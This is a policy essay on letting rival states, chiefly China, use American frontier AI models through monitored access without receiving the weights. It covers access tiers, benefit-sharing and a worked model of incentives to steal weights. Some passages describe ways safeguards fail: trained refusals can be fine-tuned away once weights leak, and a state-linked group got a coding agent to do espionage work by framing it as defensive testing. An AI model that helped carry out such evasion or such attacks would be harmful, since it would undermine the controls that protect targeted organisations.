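# Offering rival states monitored access to frontier AI models instead of the model weights

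## What a rival state would be offered

Monitored access is a proposed arrangement in which a state that leads in artificial intelligence would let rival governments use its best models without giving them the weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. The rival's officials, scientists or companies would send questions and tasks over a network to computers that the leading side controls, and receive the answers. The developer would watch for misuse, limit how much each user could ask, and refuse some kinds of work.

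The proposal concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. The provider state is the one where the developer is based and whose law binds the developer. The recipient state is the one offered access. In most of the debate, the provider is the United States and the recipient is China.

### Weights, inference and APIs

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer feeds enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and a program adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Training a frontier model can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and a single answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training cost.

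Most users have no access to the weights. They use a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends text to the developer's computers, which run the model and send text back.

Weights are worth stealing because they are an ordinary computer file, which anyone who gets hold of it can copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that people can inspect and share such a file as information, and can also use it as a tool on the right computer. A thief who copied the file would skip the research, the data collection and the training run, and would need only enough chips for inference. The thief could also remove the model's refusals with some further training, which would be far cheaper than the original training. The thief would find it harder to build the next model without the training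 code, the data and the people who understand both. But for the current model, holding the weights is close to having trained it, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, was writing about how developers should share powerful new models, a problem that had little to do with rival states. If a developer published a model, researchers could study it and businesses could build on it, but anyone could also use it for harm, and the developer would have no way of knowing. If the developer withheld it, outsiders could not check its safety and its useful applications would go unused. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter summary of the argument, notes that developers withheld many of the strongest models of the time.

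Publishing only part of a model does not solve this. Microsoft researchers tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but a user who found a substitute online had a complete working chatbot. Shevlane concluded that technical know-how in general has no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. The developer also cannot recall what it has published, and recipients can pass it on.

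Structured access is Shevlane's name for a third course. The developer sets up a controlled interaction between the user and the AI system, designed to prevent harmful use and also to prevent the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Two sets of controls correspond to these aims:

- Use controls govern who may use the model, for what, and how much. Some are built into the model, as when a developer trains it without a dangerous skill. Others are matters of procedure, such as vetting customers, setting quotas and cutting off people who break the rules.
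- Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests achieves little if the user can train the refusals away again. Keeping the weights on the developer's own machines does much of this work.

Shevlane compared monitored access to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an API from 2020, under rules that prohibited uses such as targeted political advertising. If serious harms were discovered later, the developer could narrow the model's scope or withdraw it.

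Selling access through an API has since become routine, but offering it to a rival state would be new. Shevlane's scheme relies on the developer being able to admit only users who are unlikely to misuse the model. Shevlane discusses governments mainly as possible regulators, and as users only when suggesting that structured access could keep AI from those that want it for political repression. A rival government is a much more difficult customer than a software company. It has intelligence services and often AI developers of its own, no court can easily punish it for breaking the rules, and some of the uses it values most may be the ones the provider most wants to prevent.

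### Who may use American models now

Nothing like the proposal is on offer to China today. In June 2026, OpenAI's list of countries and territories where it supports its API included Afghanistan, Myanmar and South Sudan, but not China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Anyone who uses the service from an unsupported country, or offers it to others there, may have their account blocked or suspended, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. OpenAI began to enforce this seriously in July 2024, when it started blocking API traffic from these places, heise online's *OpenAI warns Chinese* reported. Some people in China still reach American chatbots through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, RTÉ found.

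Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, goes further. Its terms already barred users in China, but Chinese companies kept buying access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates, including firms more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such regions. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can compel these firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. An executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

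The other large American developers have not followed. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explained that the sales are legal because American rules restrict access to a few named frontier models but do not generally ban selling AI software to Chinese-owned firms. OpenAI told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, OpenAI serves such firms only where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse.

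So some Chinese users do have a limited form of monitored access, though it is commercial and indirect, and it depends on where a subsidiary is registered. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to end this access and keep the most advanced models from Chinese companies wherever they log in. The proposal would instead give monitored access to the rival government itself, which would require American developers to change their terms and the US government to allow it.

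The terms offered to a rival state would have to differ greatly from today's standard contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires a customer to help the company verify its identity and what it uses the service for, and bars it from using the service to train competing models. Anthropic can end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, and it accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. Outside Europe, disputes go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco under California law. A business can accept these terms because it can usually find another supplier, but a foreign ministry seems unlikely to accept them for anything important.

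### The request in Singapore

At a closed meeting in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic refused. The meeting, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was a "Track 2" dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without formally representing their governments. The New York Times broke the story in May, and The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* relayed that the refusal came on the spot.

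National Security Council staff at the White House reacted with alarm. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. They may well be right, since Chinese think tanks often work closely with the state, but they were judging a rival's motives. The request came from a think tank member at an unofficial meeting and did not commit the Chinese government to anything. The episode is decent evidence that somebody in China's policy world wanted access to the model, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept monitored access, which nobody is reported to have offered.

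Other countries besides China wanted access too. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it also helps defenders who can run it on their own systems first. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and limited it at first to about 40 American and British institutions. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that within days Indian payment companies were pressing for early access to test their own systems. By late May the Indian technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were checking their software against the model in a secure environment, according to officials quoted in Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). These firms, in a friendly country, got roughly the access that the proposal would offer a rival state.

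China still could not use Mythos, Anthropic's closed model. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private fear of the model in China. The American and Chinese governments were then preparing talks on AI, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

### Promises and objections

Supporters say monitored access would do three things, one of which is to share the benefits of frontier AI. A recipient could use a frontier model for medicine, research or the repair of its own software without having to build one. How much this is worth depends on how far behind the recipient is. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published by Geopolitechs in May 2026, collected several estimates for China. The US government's AI testing centre put the model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind,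 and the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about seven months. Monitored access would therefore let China use new capabilities some months before it could build them itself, for as long as the access and the gap both lasted. A country with no strong developers of its own would gain far more.

Supporters also expect access to reduce theft, because a government that can already use a model has less reason to risk stealing it, if using the model is all it wanted. The weights would still give it advantages that access does not, such as secrecy and the freedom to alter the model.

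The remaining promise is that safeguards would stay in force, because the developer keeps the model and can continue to refuse requests, monitor use and correct the model. A stolen copy has no such protection, and neither does an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The promise holds only if monitoring works against a state that is trying to evade it, and if that state cannot rebuild much of the model by training another on its answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now work together to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

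Recipients also have objections, and the first is dependence. A country that builds its hospitals, laboratories and ministries around a foreign model may neglect developing its own, and would then have to accept whatever terms the supplier set. Recipients may also distrust the suppliers. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that everyone should have the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. The post went viral, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). It is one engineer's opinion, but it expresses distrust of the companies that would supply the models.

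A second worry is surveillance, because every question a ministry asked would pass through computers under a rival's jurisdiction, and questions reveal plans and weaknesses. Anthropic promises business customers that it will not train models on their material and will keep it confidential unless a law or court order requires disclosure. Geopolitechs noted that Chinese experts already fear joint safety testing could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies. That fear concerns inspection of China's own models, but it would apply at least as strongly to Chinese officials' daily queries.

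The provider could also revoke or reduce access after granting it. In June 2026 Anthropic pulled its two most advanced models after the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, argued that Chinese developers, who already had low prices to advertise, could now also call themselves the more reliable suppliers. A promise from Washington not to order another cutoff might not reassure Beijing, where many observers doubt that American commitments outlast a change of politics. The provider could not easily give up the power to revoke access, because being able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous is one of the main reasons to offer access instead of copies.

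## Degrees of access between a chat window and a copy of the weights

A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls the computers that run it, as it does when users reach the model through a chat window. It loses that control once it publishes the weights. Several arrangements fall between these two, and a rival state would want to know which one it is being offered.

### Six forms of access

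The list below starts with the most limited form of access. The commercial examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

- Chat use means typing questions into the developer's own website or app.
- API use lets a ministry build the model into its own programs. Anthropic offered Claude 4 in this way.
- API use with fine-tuning also lets the recipient train the model further on its own examples, perhaps to improve its command of a language. The developer runs this training and keeps the altered weights. OpenAI offered it for GPT-5.
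- A dedicated service for one government runs under a contract that the two sides negotiate, often on computers that the developer sets aside for that customer.
- Sealed hosting puts the weights on machines inside the recipient state. Encryption and locked hardware are supposed to let people there use the model without being able to read the file.
- Transfer of the weights hands over the file itself, either to one recipient under licence or to everyone, as Meta did with Llama 4.

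In the table, "developer" includes the provider state, which can order the developer to act.

| Form | Who can copy the model | Who can change it | Who sees the queries, besides the user | Who caps the volume | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
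| API with fine-tuning | Developer | Both, on the developer's machines | Developer, along with the training examples | Developer | Developer |
| Dedicated service | Developer | Developer, and the recipient if the contract allows | Developer, within limits in the contract | Developer, under the contract | Developer |
| Sealed hosting | Developer, and the recipient if it breaks the seal | Developer, and the recipient if the contract allows | Depends on the design | Developer, up to what the local machines can handle | Both |
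| Transfer of the weights | Recipient | Recipient | Nobody outside the recipient state | Nobody, beyond the recipient's supply of chips | Recipient |

An API can give customers different degrees of access to a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the access that outside safety testers need into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sees little beyond the model's answers and refusals. Grey-box access can add the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, the full reasoning it wrote before answering, and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the hardware. This scheme is meant for testers who are helping the developer, so a rival state could probably expect only black-box access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should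 be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warned that revealing a model's internal reasoning might make its safeguards easier to bypass.

Fine-tuning through an API gives the recipient more freedom without the irreversible step of handing over the weights, which is why Kembery and colleagues suggest that developers work on it. The developer can check the training examples, test the altered model and delete it if something goes wrong. If the customer were a rival state, the developer would have to carry out these checks for every fine-tuning run to make sure the model still refused what it had refused before.

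A contract for a dedicated service can include limits that no standard contract has. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a February 2026 agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon that set explicit limits on use. A March amendment added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's commercial API. OpenAI was restricting its own government, whereas a rival state would probably want restrictions on the supplier, such as a promise not to keep the rival's queries.

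*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) distinguishes dependence on a service that foreigners operate from possession of a model that a state can run under its own control. Sealed hosting resembles ownership because the machines stand on the recipient's soil, but the recipient remains dependent as long as the seal works, since the developer can design the machines to stop unless it renews a digital key. If the seal fails, the recipient gets the weights. The host state can also attack the hardware in its own buildings for as long as it wants, which an API customer can never do. How well sealed computing works is a separate technical question. American companies have already negotiated hosting terms in the Gulf, though with friendly governments.

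Once the recipient has the weights, the developer can rely only on safeguards it built into them, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), removing text about biological hazards made one model more than ten times as resistant to learning those skills later as methods applied after training did. Methods for making a finished model forget what it knows are much less effective. The best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, which a state could complete quickly.

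American law used to treat a model's weights and remote access to the running model differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. The order of June 2026 was the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model, according to legal commentators whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms. An intermediary between the developer and the recipient would therefore not have protected the recipient.

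### What the provider can adjust

Within each form the provider can still offer more or less. Michel Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, listed levers that would let the United States share frontier AI while keeping its lead:

- It can share a narrow model, built for a purpose such as healthcare, which is easier to evaluate than a general one.
- It can share a model one to three generations behind its best.
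- It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and put filters between the model and the user to block harmful answers.
- It can watch use in real time, audit it periodically or barely look.
- It can keep the power to cut off access, or give it up.
- It can slow the model down or limit how many copies run in parallel.

Only some of these controls still work after a provider transfers the weights, and the provider can adjust little once it has chosen which model to hand over. An old model remains out of date, but the recipient may later broaden a narrow one and can remove trained refusals. Filters, monitoring, speed limits and the power to cut off access all require machines that the provider controls or has sealed.

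Limits on speed and copies matter because a state could otherwise run thousands of copies of a model on one problem, which would be more like hiring a research institute than consulting an expert. These limits do much less to prevent harmful tasks that need few queries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government test from early 2026 in which a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. No public model completed the attack at the time, but a quota low enough to prevent such an attempt would also prevent most useful work.

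Offering an older model makes sense only if it is better than what the recipient already has. With Chinese developers only months behind, a model two generations old might give China nothing new. But the gap is wider in some fields than in others. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less. Even so, an older American model might still help China with hacking, though the United States would be very reluctant to provide that help.

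### Direct access or a licensed local host

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together, much as several allies joined the American programme to build the F-35 fighter. Member countries could then receive either API access to the finished model or a copy of its weights.

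With direct access, users in every member country would send their queries to the partnership's computers through an API. The partnership would keep the weights and could use every lever on Justen's list. According to Belfield, the advantages are better security and a lower risk of misuse.

The other route would send the weights to a licensed host in each country, either a company or a public agency. The host could fine-tune the model for local purposes and offer its own API to people in that country. Answers would arrive faster, and members might insist on holding the weights. The partnership could no longer see each query as it came in or end the service by itself. It could still inspect the hosts, withdraw a licence and decide who gets the next model, but a host that ignored the loss of its licence would still have a working model.

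Belfield compares the licensed hosts to nuclear power stations that receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. An international AI agency could inspect the hosts. One important weakness in the comparison is that inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the machines, network connections and staff continuously. They would also have to check that the host was not fine-tuning the model for dangerous work.

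Each host would also need strong protection against spies. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights, and protection against a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. Belfield noted that no AI company met the third level in 2024. If the weights were sent to a dozen countries, every one of them would need to reach the fourth or fifth.

Some developers already sell both kinds of access to small models. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) offers a model with 27 billion weights through a managed API or, in selected cases, on the customer's own machines. The developer may first review the applicant's intended use, the countries where it will run the model and its controls against abuse. Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many weights. Giving a state a frontier model would require far more than reviewing its application.

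Belfield would offer rivals neither route, considering the risk of espionage and theft too high to let an adversary into the partnership. Rivals would instead get reassurance, such as redacted results of safety tests. Giving China monitored API access would therefore extend the more cautious of the two routes to a country that the plan excludes.

### Sharing access, resources or money

A leading state could also share something other than a model. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides what countries could share into three categories: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Resources include chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. API access falls into the second category, along with apps and open models.

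Leading states hesitate to provide resources because a recipient country can use them to build its own models. Chips are also of little use without people who know how to use them. A provider can adjust or withdraw rented computing power, as it can API access. Money is the most flexible of these resources, and a recipient may prefer it to in-kind help of equal value. But rich countries have a poor record of giving it away. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income for foreign aid.

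Access to finished systems suits developers, who already sell it. Dennis and colleagues suggest limiting the risks through Shevlane's structured access. They were thinking mainly of poorer countries, where price matters a great deal. At early 2025 prices, a moderate month's use of one Anthropic model cost about $18, roughly 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. China can afford that easily. Their report also notes that sharing may be redundant if similar systems spread through the market anyway, which is a more serious problem with offering China access.

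*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) aims to redistribute economic gains, transfer technology, and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Monitored access serves the last aim well if the monitoring works. It transfers little technology, because the recipient gets to use a model but doesn't learn how to make one.

### When sharing a benefit means sharing power

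Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which gives the recipient something of value without significantly changing the balance of power between the two states, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to change it. Justen treats monitored access to frontier models as a benefit, and counts the weights, unmonitored access to the best models and offensive military technology as power. Justen admits that the line is fuzzy, since even money can become a form of power if the sums are large and the giver cannot take them back.

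A model that reads medical scans falls clearly on the benefit side. Better hospitals strengthen a country in the long run but do little to help it coerce others, so the provider could probably hand over the weights without much worry. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* (*MAIAM*, 2026) proposes narrowing access as a system's capability and potential for harm rise, and warns against restricting low-risk systems out of fear of frontier models. A medical model that designs new molecules is harder to classify because it may help find poisons as well as drugs.

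It is much harder to decide whether to offer rivals a tool that finds flaws in their own software. GovAI lists defensive applications such as cybersecurity tools among the things that states could share to strengthen collective security. Justen suggests giving rivals narrow, mainly defensive models in return for promises to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to steal weights. But most countries run the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that a Chinese ministry finds in its own computers is probably in American ones too. The ministry can report the flaw so that it gets fixed, or keep it secret and exploit it. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for it to be fixed before anyone exploited it, but an intelligence service might have kept the same discovery secret.

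The model cannot reliably distinguish attackers from defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent for espionage by passing its work off as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a campaign against about thirty organisations. A provider could restrict the tool to code that the recipient wrote itself, or immediately report every flaw the tool finds to the software's maker. Either condition would make the tool less useful for attack, but the recipient could still fix flaws that the provider's own spies were using, so even honest defensive use would shift the balance between the two states somewhat.

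Giving a rival state unlimited use of a general model for weapons research is power-sharing, even though the weights never leave the developer's computers. The developer might log every query and be able to end the service within minutes, but it could not take back the designs, test results and expertise the recipient had already gained. Whether an offer shares power therefore depends less on the form of access than on what the recipient may use the model for, how much use is allowed, and what remains useful after access ends. Justen can treat monitored access as a benefit only if the monitoring prevents uses like weapons research.

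A modest offer also limits what the United States can get in return. Justen argues that benefits might not be enough to persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI. China could fear that the United States would later break the agreement and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return for a major concession. Monitored access might still be a fair exchange for a smaller concession, such as cooperation on a particular danger, that China could reverse if the access stopped.

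## Whether access would weaken the motive to steal

A government that wants a rival's frontier model can try to steal the weights, build its own model or make do with something weaker. The argument that monitored access would make theft less attractive runs as follows:

1. Rivals want the weights largely for what the model can do.
2. Access supplies much of what the model can do.
3. A state with access has something to lose if the provider catches it stealing.
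4. Theft therefore pays less for a state with access than for a state without it.

### What rivals want from the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives figures for how much a thief would save by skipping training. The computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

A state would probably want to use a stolen model itself, since it could hardly make money by selling access to it. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a hastily written list of motives for stealing weights, Banerjee doubts that Russia has enough chips to undercut OpenAI's prices. Selling access might be profitable if the developer had never released the model. The generally weak profit motive supports the first premise, because a thief who wants to use the model wants roughly what access provides.

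But a state with AI developers of its own may care more about learning how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the weights from the techniques and design know-how behind them. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while stolen know-how can improve every model trained afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had obtained the method before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but could have made each later one much more useful. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Such savings would matter a great deal to China, which has capable engineers and limited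 access to advanced chips.

Supporters can reply that a spy who wanted know-how would seek it from code, internal documents and researchers, since the weights reveal only some of it. Access could therefore weaken the motive to steal weights even if it did not affect the motive to steal methods. That would be a smaller benefit, because an intelligence service that no longer needed a copy of the current model could assign the same people to steal the training methods for the next one.

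### What access leaves out

Much of a government's work with AI could be done as well over a network as on its own machines. A hospital or a chemistry laboratory, for example, needs good answers and has little use for the model weights. For such users, access is in some ways better than a stolen copy, because the developer supplies the chips, repairs faults and replaces the model when a better one is ready. A stolen copy gets no such updates, so the thief would have to steal again to get the next model.

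The trouble is that access excludes the uses for which a state would be most willing to steal:

- Secret military work is hard to do on a rival's computers. A general staff would not send its war plans through them.
- A thief can remove the safeguards and use the model to attack networks or design weapons. The provider would try to prevent both.
- Researchers with the weights can study the inside of the model, experiment on it and build on it.
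- A stolen copy would keep working in a war, when the provider would almost certainly end the service.

The best reply is that a rival can do some of this with models it already has. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and the Chinese military can run them in secret, without safeguards and in wartime. For these purposes, stolen weights are useful only to the extent that they outperform Chinese models. In most fields, that advantage may be too small to justify a major operation. It may well be large enough for finding software flaws, where the gap was wide in mid-2026. But strong domestic models also make access less valuable, so this reply applies best to the rivals that would gain least from the offer.

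### What a caught thief would lose

A state that steals from a foreign AI company today risks sanctions, diplomatic protests and charges against officers it will never hand over. If its companies and laboratories relied on the provider's models, it would also risk losing access to those models, a penalty the provider could impose immediately and without anyone else's cooperation.

Others have also proposed using access as an inducement. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggested that an international body could offer safe AI technology to countries that accept rules on developing it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when being first is very valuable, it works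 only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Both proposals concern what the recipient builds, which is easier to police than a promise not to steal, because theft is done in secret.

The provider would have to detect the theft, work out who was responsible and be willing to act. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even a detected breach may bring no penalty. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technologies from an online forum where employees discussed them, but did not reach the systems that held its AI. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), executives believed the hacker was a private individual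 with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI. If a provider mistook a state's hacker for a private individual, the state would keep its access.

Relying on access also creates a new reason to steal the weights, one that grows stronger the more a government would lose by being cut off. A government that has built a foreign model into its ministries, and remembers the shutdown of June 2026, may want a copy as a backup.

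Supporters have reasonable answers to both points. The risk of detection can deter theft even if some operations stay hidden, because the intelligence service cannot know beforehand whether its own will be detected. A government that wants a backup could legally download an open-weight model, which would be weaker but which nobody would punish it for having. These answers are more persuasive for a state that uses access heavily in civilian life and has only a modest interest in the forbidden uses.

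### How access could help a thief

Even if all three premises hold, access could make theft more attractive by making it easier. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some involve no hacking, such as bribing an employee or getting an agent hired, and one is access that the organisation has approved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain know-how. The experts they consulted rated human channels as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading intelligence services. These experts were especially worried about employees accidentally revealing something in casual conversation or at a conference.

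Serving a foreign government would create many such conversations, because its officials would meet support engineers, contract negotiators and security staff. They would learn who works on what and which complaints get a technical answer, and some of them might be intelligence officers. There is also a technical risk. Ho and colleagues warned that developers may struggle to protect the systems that serve a widely used model from attempts to copy its weights.

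How much this matters depends on the form of access. An ordinary API account brings little contact, and a rival's spies can probably open one already through a front company. A dedicated government service involves far more contact, and sealed hosting also puts the weights within the recipient's physical reach. The provider could reduce the risk by giving the customer a separate support team that has no access to the weights or to research staff, but the service would be worse because fewer people could explain to the customer why the model had failed at something.

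### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. All the numbers in it are invented, and they estimate no real government's choices.

Let W be the value of the weights to a rival, p the chance that an attempt to steal them succeeds, and c the cost of the attempt. A rival without access gains on average

pW − c

by trying. If W = 100, p = 0.3 and c = 10, the gain is 30 − 10 = 20, and theft is worth attempting.

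Now suppose the rival has access worth A. The weights can do everything that access can, so a successful theft adds only W − A to what the rival already has. If the attempt fails, the provider detects it with probability q and ends the access, which costs the rival A. On average, theft now adds

p(W − A) − (1 − p)qA − c.

Let q = 0.5. If access is worth 60, the result is 12 − 21 − 10 = −19, and the rival does better by not stealing the weights. If access is worth only 10, the result is 27 − 3.5 − 10 = 13.5, so the rival still gains by stealing, though less than the 20 it would have gained without access.

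Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even value:

A = (pW − c) / (p + (1 − p)q) = 20 / 0.65, or about 31.

Each unit of access lowers the payoff from theft by 0.65. Of this, 0.30 comes from the chance that the thief succeeds and gets something it already had, and 0.35 from the chance that it fails, is detected and loses its access.

An offer clears the break-even value only if the usage limits leave the rival enough of what it wants. Imagine a rival for which 60 of the 100 units come from science, industry and civil administration, and 40 from secret military work, attack tools and a wartime reserve. Generous civilian access is worth 60 to this rival, which makes theft the worse choice. If quotas halve the civilian value, access is worth 30, and theft becomes the better choice by a margin of 0.5. A second rival wants the same weights mainly for its armed forces and values the civilian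 uses at only 10. No civilian quota, however large, would stop it from stealing. The provider could deter this rival only by allowing the military work that the limits exist to prevent.

The other numbers matter as well. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Gain from theft without access | With access worth 10 | With access worth 60 | Break-even value of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
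| None | 20 | 13.5 | −19 | 31 |
| The provider seldom detects a failed attempt (q = 0.1) | 20 | 16.3 | −2.2 | 54 |
| An attempt costs little (c = 2) | 28 | 21.5 | −11 | 43 |
| Security is better (p = 0.15) | 5 | −0.75 | −29.5 | 9 |
| Access brings contacts that raise p from 0.3 to 0.5 | 20 | 32.5 | −5 | 53 |

A major power could realistically steal the weights at low cost. RAND pointed out that a state that already has hacking teams and tools pays much less for one more operation than an outsider would pay starting from scratch. A low chance of detection is also plausible, for the reasons given above.

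The row on contacts shows the worst result for the provider. An offer that allows very little use and also helps the rival's spies raises the gain from theft to 32.5, compared with 20 under no access. A provider that plans to allow very little use should be particularly careful about how much contact the offer involves.

Better security does more than a small offer of access. Halving the thief's chance of success cuts the gain from theft when no access is offered from 20 to 5, and access worth only 9 is then enough to make theft unprofitable. But better security may also give states more reason to race to build very advanced AI. According to *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a state has less to fear from losing that race if it expects to be able to steal the winner's weights, so securing them makes losing worse. Access could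 offset some of this by leaving the loser with something, so there is a case for combining it with strong security.

The formula also leaves out the risk of losing access, which would change the results. A thief who succeeds may still lose access to later models if the provider finds out, so theft is less attractive than it appears in the table. But the provider may also end access for reasons unrelated to theft. A rival that saw only an even chance of keeping access worth 60 might value it at about 30, just below the break-even value.

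### What is known about attempts to steal weights

In 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. The models belonged to Meta and the French developer Mistral, and RAND did not attribute either leak to a state. Before the leaks, Meta had given copies of its model's weights to researchers, and Mistral had given copies to early customers. The leaks are a good reason not to hand out weights, but they are not evidence about API access.

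Worry about state theft grew in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff, and that it sped up these changes after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January. In May the House Judiciary Committee was considering how to stop the theft of AI secrets, including model weights, according to The Washington Times (2025). Another House committee had accused DeepSeek's staff of infiltrating American models and breaking the companies' terms of service. A Chinese embassy spokesman called that committee's claims "groundless".

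The warnings were more insistent by 2026. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, July 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. David Feith, a former US official, testified that China's intelligence services have every reason to follow American innovation into private companies such as the frontier AI labs. His inference about motive is sensible and very likely correct, but it does not show that anyone has taken a model.

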